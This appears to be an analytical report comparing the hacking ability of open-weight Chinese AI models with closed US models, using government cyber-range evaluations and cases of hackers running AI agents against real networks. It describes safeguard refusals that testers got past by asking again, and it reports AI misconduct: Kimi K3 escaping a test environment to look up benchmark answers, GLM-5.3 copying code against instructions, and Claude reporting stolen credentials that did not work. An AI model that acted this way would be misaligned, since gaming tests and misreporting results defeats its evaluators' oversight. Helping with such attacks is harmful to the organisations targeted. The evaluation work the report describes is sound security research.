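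Political bias is unlikely to explain CAISI's main results on GLM-5.2, although the politics around its earlier report gave readers reason to be careful. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented that report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also tested whether the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which is a separate matter from hacking. But in its later work on GLM-5.2, CAISI credited the Chinese model with resisting jailbreaks and hijacking, and British and private evaluators broadly agree with its estimate of the model's hacking skill.

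In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications, compared with 36.7% for the DeepSeek model. On CyBench, both scored 40.0%, far below OpenAI's GPT-5 at 73.5%.

In its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months, but a developer is free to publish the results that suit it. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

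GLM-5.2 appeared to narrow the overall gap from about eight months to about six, but two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, and CAISI changed some of its tests between 2025 and 2026. The change in security is easier to see, though the tests differed there too. Z.ai's model did not share DeepSeek's weakness against jailbreaks and hijacking. Its main safeguard problem was that it helped build exploits when the request did not mention a malicious purpose.

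Z.ai had published no hacking, hijacking or refusal results of its own for GLM-5.2. It disclosed more about GLM-5.3, which it announced in August and had trained specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, and at first gave only selected security partners access. It delayed releasing the weights publicly to allow for safety testing because of the model's hacking skill, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late October, after the weights had become public, GLM-5.3 had completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for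 an openly available model.

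## The UK institute's tests of Moonshot's Kimi models

In most of CAISI's hacking tests, a model works on one program or one puzzle. Someone attacking a company has to get through a whole network, where each step depends on the ones before it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on both kinds of work, and in 2026 it evaluated two models from Moonshot AI. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. In December, AISI found that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, attacked simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June with restricted access.

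### Short tasks and cyber ranges

AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what software does without its source code, attacking a website or breaking badly designed encryption. AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. For its July comparison of open and closed models, it used 70 of its 96 tasks to include results from older models. Eighteen suited someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Another 25 required one to three years of security experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

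The cyber ranges test whether a model can combine such skills without help. Experts build a simulated network with weaknesses that form a route to a final target. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk published by the safety research group FAR.AI, a range differs from a puzzle because it resembles the systems people want to protect, its score depends on more than finding a hidden piece of text, and its layout is complicated enough that the model has to plan.

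AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, and its score is the number of steps it completes. Some steps take more work than others, so a model that reaches step 16 has not necessarily done half the work. The score also doesn't show why a model stopped, which could be because it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of what it had learned.

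The Last Ones leaves out much of what protects a real company. It has no staff watching for intruders, no security software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. A careless attack that tries hundreds of passwords can therefore score as well as a quiet one, although a well-run bank might stop it within minutes. The model also doesn't have to break in from outside, and the builders made sure that a route exists. These omissions matter less for a small firm where nobody reads the security alerts.

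### The gap in July 2026

AISI measures the cyber gap much as CAISI does, by counting the months since the release of a closed model with similar results. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's published gap of four to seven months therefore spans two separate results, rather than giving a margin of error around one estimate. AISI considered the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

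The gap was six to ten months for the open models from the first nine months of 2025 that AISI tested internally. By July 2026 it had narrowed more for some open models than for others. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when new.

UK AISI also cautioned against using its July result to predict whether open models would keep up. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, and no open model had yet matched them.

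### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Its licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but this requirement does not apply to internal use, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

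The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment on 23 July. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The table combines the institutes' results with scores reported by The Decoder.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
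| Browser flaws turned into full code execution (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

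Taking over a network can require less specialist skill than writing a browser exploit, which may explain why the model could take over a whole network but couldn't finish a single browser exploit. An intruder can often get through a neglected network using stolen passwords, careless settings and published attack code. Writing a new exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine is a specialist's job, and many successful intruders could not do it.

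CAISI's overall rating of K3's hacking ability is less certain than its ratings of other models because it is based only on ExploitBench. K3 seems to have been weakest in the area that test covers, so the rating probably understates how useful the model would be for other parts of an intrusion.

### Did the tests underrate K3?

AISI limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens. A model that reasons at length before every action can take fewer actions within that limit, and may reach it before doing all it is capable of. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an article on the news site Yellow, reports that in AISI's earlier tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, which is some evidence that the limit mattered. On the short tasks, however, AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used all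 96 tasks, and each open model still performed like the same closed ones. The token limit therefore casts more doubt on K3's range score than on the estimated gap on short tasks.

Another objection is that testers made only limited efforts to draw out the models' full abilities, as AISI acknowledged about its July tests of open models. Attackers who use one model for months have more time to learn how it behaves. Leaving out a recommended prompt lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, and a similar omission could reduce a model's performance much more over a 32-step attack.

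The Decoder offered a different explanation for K3's low exploit scores, which is that Moonshot may have used distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve K3. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so if the accusation is true, K3 could have learned general programming from Fable's answers while seeing few examples of exploit development.

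The distillation account is plausible, but it isn't needed to explain K3's scores. When ExploitBench tested Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, neither achieved full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, and nobody attributes that to distillation. Models seem to gain the ability to write full exploits late in their development, whoever trains them. The distillation account also implies that K3's weakness would last only until Moonshot gave its models another way to learn the skill. The weakness shrank in the next model, within about three months.

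### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the phase in which a model practises tasks. This training covered hundreds of subject areas at once. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the command-line test, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

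The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws increased with post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot attributed this to security material in some of the general training data and to some practice tasks that involved security. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it meant to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It told the press that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The announcement came about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

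Moonshot then compared the release version with one trained on the unfiltered data. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its own choosing. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the release version 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

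The apparent size of the reduction from filtering depends on the measure. The unfiltered model scored about 57 percentage points higher than K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or a sixth of the gain. But filtering also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and the same change in ability produces a smaller change in percentage points as scores approach 100%. CAISI's ability scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, accounts for this. On that scale, the unfiltered model gained about 510 points over K3 and filtering removed about 140, a little over a quarter of the gain. By either measure, the released model is far better at this work than its predecessor.

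K3 achieved code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of those in ExploitBench, an outside test, so Moonshot's test is probably much easier. K3.1 Pro's 81% on Moonshot's test does not mean that it could exploit four out of five flaws in an up-to-date browser.

### The December ranges

By the time K3.1 Pro appeared, AISI had built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three of these ranges on 8 December. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) describes how the three ranges differ.

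"Doing Life" is a small company network with basic protections. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and the machines sign their traffic so an intruder can't easily tamper with it. The model starts inside the network and has 23 steps to complete. "Doing Life Advanced" adds software updates and gives user accounts fewer privileges. The model starts outside with no password, and its only way in is a vulnerable website the builders left exposed. "Zero Energy" has no planted route, and a security review found no known way to break in.

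| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 completed, average step 20 | 2 of 10 completed, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 completed | 0 of 10 completed, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 completed | 0 of 12 completed |

AISI gave both models the same standard hacking tools and a budget of 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the earlier limit. It disabled Mythos 5's safeguards and ran K3.1 Pro as released. It also cut both models off from the internet, which was sensible because K3 had escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

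K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify it. In July, DeepSeek V4 Pro had refused some of the short tasks, mostly reverse engineering, though AISI got past these refusals by asking a few more times. Moonshot seems to have relied on filtering the data and on keeping its open model less capable than the closed ones. The December tests found no sign that it had trained the model to refuse such requests.

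### What "matched" can mean

Ten attempts say little about how often a model succeeds. If a model's true success rate is *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. A 95% interval collects the values of *p* that fit the result reasonably well. For K3.1 Pro's three successes in ten, it runs from about 7% to 65%. With a true rate of 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in only about one series in 40, and with a true rate of 65% it would succeed three or fewer times about equally rarely. For Mythos 5's two successes in ten, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

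The two intervals overlap almost completely, so K3.1 Pro's extra success is no evidence that it is better. Two models that both succeed 25% of the time would get different totals in nearly four out of five such comparisons. The test could also miss a real difference, since a model that succeeds 50% of the time would fail to outscore one that succeeds 20% of the time in about one comparison in nine. AISI would need around 300 attempts per model to distinguish reliably between true success rates of 30% and 20%.

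The average step is more informative because it includes every attempt, even the failures. Averages of 20 and 19 out of 23 make a very large difference between the models less likely. AISI says it cannot rule out modest differences.

Zero Energy adds almost nothing to the comparison, although AISI counts it among the three ranges on which the models performed comparably. Neither model solved it, and two models that fail the same hard test may still differ widely in ability. The range does separate both models from newer ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, though AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards and a setup error gave them extra starting access.

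"Matched" here means only that the open model got about as far as Mythos 5 on two small networks with planted weaknesses and no one defending them. The December tests did not cover exploit development, where Mythos 5 may still have a large lead, or cloud services, which many companies now depend on. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports AISI's warning that the results do not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

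K3.1 Pro got through a network protected by antivirus software three times without human help. A single success is enough to prove that it can, so the small sample does not weaken this conclusion.

### Filtering data while keeping agent skills

K3.1 Pro's range results from December can't establish that Moonshot's filtering failed, because AISI tested only the filtered model. The unfiltered version might have completed Doing Life six times in ten, or it might have done no better than the filtered one. Moonshot measured the effect of filtering on exploits, while AISI measured how well the model could attack a network, so the two sets of results concern different skills.

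Filtering is likely to have less effect on network attacks, because an agent working through a network spends much of its time reading error messages, keeping notes, trying another approach when one fails and tracking which password opened which machine. A model learns these skills from repairing software or running servers. Moonshot kept that training and greatly expanded it, because the same training makes the model worth buying. A developer could remove all training on hacking and still produce a model that helps intruders competently, if it trained the model well enough in system administration.

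Filtering also began only after the original training of Kimi K3, the model from which K3.1 Pro was developed, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Filtering the data from the start might achieve a bigger reduction, but it would require training a new model from scratch.

The filtering still has some value. Someone who downloads the weights can train the missing skills back in, but Moonshot's comparison suggests that this would gain them less than ten points on its test, so few people have much reason to try. The filtering also kept K3.1 Pro from becoming the best open model on that test, because the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which outscored the released one. Moonshot published the score with and without filtering, which Maier calls rare. Alibaba said it had also filtered attack data out of Qwen4-Max's training, but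 gave no such comparison.

Between July and October, general training raised Moonshot's hacking score much faster than filtering lowered it. A company that wants to keep its open models below a fixed level of hacking ability would probably have to limit their agent skills too, or delay releasing them. Moonshot's stated aim is easier to meet, because the company says only that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that standard rises whenever a competitor releases a better model.

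### What an attack costs

Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5, as Martin notes, so the tests do not show which model is cheaper for the same result.

An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. If these cost as much as successful ones, a model that succeeds three times in ten costs about $140 per success. Given the 95% interval for the success rate, that cost could be from about $65 to $630. Even $630 is less than a security consultant usually charges for a day's work.

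Low prices let an attacker make up for unreliability by trying again. With a 30% success rate, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. But attempts against a real company would not be independent. A failed attempt might alert someone who changes the passwords, or it might reveal information that helps the next attempt. Retrying works better for a criminal who is content to get into any of a thousand small firms than for a spy who needs one particular ministry.

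According to UK AISI's July figures, a full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. DeepSeek's model was much worse at the long attack, so its low price is more useful for simple jobs that an attacker wants to repeat many times.

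These prices are for hosted access. Attackers who want privacy have to run the model themselves, and even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

### Other measurements of the gap

Irregular, a private security research firm, ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and reached conclusions similar to the joint assessment's. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on them, and closed models began to succeed only in early 2026. K3 was good at adapting published exploits to new environments, building its own tools and checking each stage before starting the next. But it solved nothing in FrontierCyber, a set of open-ended searches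 for flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the best closed models are still ahead mostly because they are more reliable over long sessions, and less because of what they know about security. That would fit K3's one success in ten on The Last Ones.

GLM-5.3 later did better than K3, solving three of 13 scenarios, and it refused none of the attack tasks. According to AsiaOne, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had copied code from memory after testers told it not to. The resulting answers were correct but did not demonstrate the skill under test, a problem that an evaluator would miss by checking only whether the model succeeded.

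The gap was much smaller in Anthropic's tests, where GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. A model's cyber capability can therefore look nearly level with the frontier on one test and far behind on another within a few weeks.

| Estimate, 2026 | Open model | Closed comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
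| UK AISI, July, ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Leading open models | Leading closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| NIST, reported in October | GLM-5.3 | Leading US models | About 4 months |
| AISI, December, ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

Epoch AI made its estimate before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which may explain part of the difference from AISI's December figure. The choice of closed model may explain more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on April's Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the two Doing Life ranges, K3.1 Pro matched a level that closed models had reached more than six months earlier. Ten attempts per model are too few to tell these possibilities apart, so the December result is compatible with both Epoch AI's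 estimate and AISI's.

### The gap as warning time

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models mainly because the gap gives defenders time to prepare. Until an open model catches up with a closed one, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

That time starts when the closed model appears, and defenders can easily miss it. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. On 8 December, about a month after the open model became available to download, AISI reported that the two were comparable. A company that waited for a government test of the open model would have had no warning. It would have done better to treat the test of each new closed model as a forecast of what open models could do roughly six months later.

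OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a gap of four to seven months would put an equally capable open model between March and June 2027. The NCSC gives a less precise forecast, that open-weight models will match today's closed frontier some time in 2027. Both forecasts assume that open developers can keep following the closed ones. AISI left open in July whether they could, and K3.1 Pro's results on the new ranges are some evidence that they can.

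Even if the gap in months stays the same, the difference in ability can grow. AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. A model 4.5 months behind the leader can handle tasks about two thirds as long at the slower pace, but only about half as long at the faster one. Defenders with the best closed models would then have a larger advantage over attackers using open ones, but the attackers' tools would also be improving faster.

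Not every defender has those models. According to Martin, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, so a British hospital could learn what threats were coming but couldn't use the same model to prepare. AISI repeats the NCSC's advice to invest in basic security, which doesn't require AI. K3.1 Pro broke into the Doing Life range in three of ten attempts despite its basic protections. It never got through Zero Energy, the only range whose builders had left no known weakness.

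## Hackers who used DeepSeek

In the summer of 2026, security firms published evidence that hackers were using DeepSeek's models against real networks. On 30 July, Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker in southern China who let a DeepSeek model choose targets and attack them. In August, Bloomberg reported a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating work to AI. The hacker's case is well documented, but the AI did not breach anything. The doubling would matter far more if AI caused it, but there is little public evidence that it did.

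### The hacker in Zhuhai

Unit 42 discovered the operation because the hacker's AI agent exposed it. The hacker controlled the agent through Telegram, and in response to one message, the agent started a file server that opened the hacker's entire home folder to the internet. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that his team could read the configuration files and chat logs, and so watch the hacker "testing and trying various attacks".

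These files also contained DeepSeek's name and its reasoning at each step, which made the model easy to identify. The agent connected directly to DeepSeek's hosted service, so the hacker was not running downloaded weights. An open-source program called Hermes Agent gave the model access to a command line.

Unit 42 reconstructed one session from 7 May and found no record of human input after the opening task. The model picked a program with a published flaw, found 84 copies of it online and identified one that looked vulnerable, but that copy's settings blocked the attack. It then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a tool for automating office work, with about 25,000 copies exposed in China. It sampled about 100 of them and found three running outdated versions, but none of the three met the conditions for the attack. The model identified one of those conditions only when it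 reread the attack code after choosing its targets.

Unit 42 concluded that the attacks had narrowly failed, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. The small sample gives that view some support. If one in a thousand of those 25,000 systems had been exploitable, a random sample of 100 would have missed all 25 or so of them nine times out of ten. Unit 42's claim that the model did "hundreds of hours" of targeting work in minutes is less convincing. An ordinary script can also check 100 addresses in minutes, so the model mainly saved the time a person would have spent reading about flaws and choosing between products.

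The hacker had more success working manually. Unit 42 confirmed that the hacker stole data from three organisations through a known flaw in Citrix remote-access equipment and ran commands on 11 data-analysis servers. The hacker attacked one target, a Malaysian government body, over several days. The AI-run attacks targeted systems inside China.

Some of this manual work may also have involved AI, and if a model did contribute to the thefts, it may have been an American one. The hacker had given OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, full access to folders used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 noticed a correlation between those folders and the successful attacks. Unit 42 could not recover the chat logs to check whether Codex had helped. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

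Unit 42 attributed the campaign mainly through the hacker's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. There, under an alias, the hacker maintained a tool that collects news of software flaws and uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones. Unit 42 described the hacker as a Chinese-speaking opportunist based in Zhuhai and did not claim a link to the state.

Another campaign, which the security firm Hunt.io found in June, did more damage. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Hunt.io followed the fingerprint of a known control server to 13 servers in Hong Kong. One had an open folder of 2,431 files, including operators' notes in Simplified Chinese. *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the operators used both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro to rework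 exploits and make phishing pages. They stole employee data from a Thai government system and breached an Afghan government complaints system. It is unclear how much of this they could have done without the models.

### Did AI double the attacks?

TeamT5's evidence that state-affiliated groups use AI includes scripts and logs it had recently obtained from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story.

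| Group | Work given to AI | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi | Writing exploit code | DeepSeek |
| Huapi | Attacking a Taiwanese company's email system | A Chinese model, probably DeepSeek |
| Teleboyi | Collecting 1,000 internet addresses and mapping a company's domains | DeepSeek |
| Slime22 | Moving through a Taiwanese technology company's network | Claude Code |

TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used. In the Slime22 case, people broke into the company and set up the tools before handing over to Claude. Bloomberg did not describe how the other three groups divided the work between people and AI, or how TeamT5 linked the groups to the Chinese state.

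The doubling is harder to assess because Bloomberg gave no starting figure, dates or definition of an attack, and TeamT5 does not appear to have published them elsewhere. A doubling in the number of organisations breached would be far more serious than a doubling in network scans, which one group could cause by leaving a program running.

Better detection could explain part of the rise. The newly obtained scripts and logs would help TeamT5 recognise attacks it had previously missed, and an agent that tries many things quickly may set off more alarms than a careful person. If TeamT5 used to notice one attack in five and now notices two in five, its count would double without any increase in attacks.

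The groups may also have hired more people or bought better tools. The security firm CyCraft found a start-up of about ten employees that sold hacking software to at least four groups, charging 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a larger contractor whose platforms the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. It worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the PLA. The contractor's operation began in 2018, and engineers built its scanning platform years before an AI agent could have done the job. Growth in this market could increase attacks with or without language models.

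Taiwan's official figures do not show a doubling by the end of 2025. The National Security Bureau logged 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, a rise of less than 10%. The comparison is rough because the figures leave out private companies and do not separate the groups that TeamT5 follows from other attackers. If those groups did double their attacks, the increase probably came in 2026 or had little effect on such a large total.

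TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) also found AI in more stages of state-aligned intrusions in the first half of 2026, with China-aligned groups using it to improve exploits and build malware. To show that AI adoption caused the doubling, TeamT5 would need to compare the number of victims of groups that adopted AI early with that of groups that adopted it late, using the same detection methods for both. On the public evidence, AI is a plausible cause of the increase, but so are better detection and a growing hacking industry.

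### The campaign Anthropic stopped

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign while it was still running, because the hackers were using Claude on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had built an attack framework around Claude Code. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

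Claude mapped the targets' networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence analysts. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into the networks, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

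Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. That figure does not cover building the framework. In an interview with CyberScoop, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this step "human intensive" and the hardest part of the system. *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025) reports that Klein thought one person using the finished framework could do the work of about ten. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

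Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans cut off the hackers' access to Claude but could not remove the framework they had built. If building the framework was the hardest part, the group could probably have adapted it to another model with much less work. Anthropic, which acknowledged that "we only have visibility into Claude usage", would not have seen this happen.

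Outsiders cannot verify much of the account. Anthropic did not explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state, and some security researchers doubted the report. Uren found it credible but thought the campaign looked more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a normal intelligence operation.

A provider can learn a lot about the people behind an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traced another Chinese-speaking group to the city of Changsha. The group had targeted about fifty organisations and used Claude to search security products for unknown flaws. Anthropic worked out that two of the group's members were computing undergraduates and that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company.

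### What investigators lose when the model is private

Who can see an attacker's requests depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's servers | Anthropic, which publishes some cases | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek's servers | DeepSeek, and the Chinese authorities if they demand the records | DeepSeek |
| The attacker's own machines | The attacker | Nobody else, short of seizing or disabling the machines |

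The hacker in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's servers, so DeepSeek could have detected and stopped the attacks. Unit 42 did not report any action by the company, and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about hackers' use of its models. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the models' developers do not report criminal misuse. If a Chinese provider shares nothing, foreign investigators can therefore learn little more from it than if the hacker had run the model on a private machine.

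When attackers run the model themselves, no provider can warn the victims during the attack. Investigators also have no provider records of the attackers' requests to the model, which often reveal what they wanted, or of their account details, which may reveal who they are. A provider can see one customer attacking 30 organisations at once. Without those records, investigators have to connect the attacks by comparing evidence from each victim, and some victims never notice the intrusion.

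According to Lee, the Israeli security firm Dream found that up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwan's government over four days in early July 2026, mapping 21 government systems, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could reconstruct the attack in detail but could not determine which model had run it. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source.

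Investigators can still examine the victims' logs, the malware and the servers that controlled it. AI can also leave traces in the code. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes malware from a group that the security firm Bitdefender calls SilkParasite. The malware contained leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys. Two of the programs had the same overall design but were written in different programming languages, and Bitdefender suspects that the group gave an AI system the same specification twice. These clues suggest that the group used AI but do not identify the model, and a hurried human programmer could leave some of them too.

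The attacker's own computer provides much better evidence because it may hold settings, logs and even the model's weights. Unit 42 and Hunt.io got such files only because someone had left a server open. CyCraft found thousands of the start-up's screenshots on a public shared drive. Investigators therefore know most about careless attackers, and groups that protect their files may use different models.

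Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so identifying the model may not help investigators identify the attacker. AI also weakens older methods of attribution. Analysts often link attacks by finding shared code, but SilkParasite used seven families of malware, five of them previously unknown. Bitdefender still had medium confidence that the group was linked to China. Anthropic now warns that a sophisticated attack is no longer a reliable sign of a well-funded group, because AI lets individuals do work that once took a skilled team.

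### Why hackers use American models when Chinese ones are free

Anthropic's 2025 report that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code puzzled some readers, because such a group could have run a Chinese model privately. *China's AI Revolution* (2025), a post on a personal blog, argued that a real state group would have set up its own copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2 instead. TeamT5 and Hunt.io, neither of which sells Claude, later weakened that argument when both found Chinese hackers using Claude. Their findings do not confirm Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign, but they make it more believable that a state-backed group would use Claude.

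American models were also better at the time. In CAISI's tests, even Kimi K2 Thinking, released after the campaign, was far behind OpenAI's GPT-5 on hacking puzzles. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that Western models are still "highly sought-after" but that hackers need much more effort to get past their safeguards. He said hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly capable and has weak safeguards. The quality gap has since narrowed, so it is a better explanation for the use of Claude in 2025 than it would be now.

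Cost probably also affects which models hackers choose. Running a free model still requires expensive hardware, and TeamT5's researchers had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run. American models can be cheap for criminals, because Anthropic describes a trade in stolen and resold access that lets attackers run a model at someone else's expense and under someone else's name. An attacker with a stolen Claude account may therefore pay less than one who rents servers for a free model.

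The evidence that hackers chose DeepSeek out of habit is weaker, though habit is a reasonable guess because many hackers are programmers and may simply use the coding tools they already know. The Zhuhai hacker seems to have compared several options instead, setting up Claude Code, Codex, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax alongside DeepSeek. Unit 42 thinks that the controls on Western models pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek. OpenAI's refusals support that explanation, but the hacker's Claude Code history contained only setup and connection tests, so it doesn't show whether Claude would have refused.

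The published cases are also a biased sample, because American companies publish some of the misuse they catch. Google also reports on hackers' use of AI, and in 2026 it identified what it believes is the first case of a criminal planning to use AI-written code to exploit a previously unknown flaw. If American providers published one in ten cases of misuse, and outsiders discovered only one in 200 cases involving Chinese models, equal numbers of published cases would mean that hackers misused Chinese models 20 times as often as American ones.

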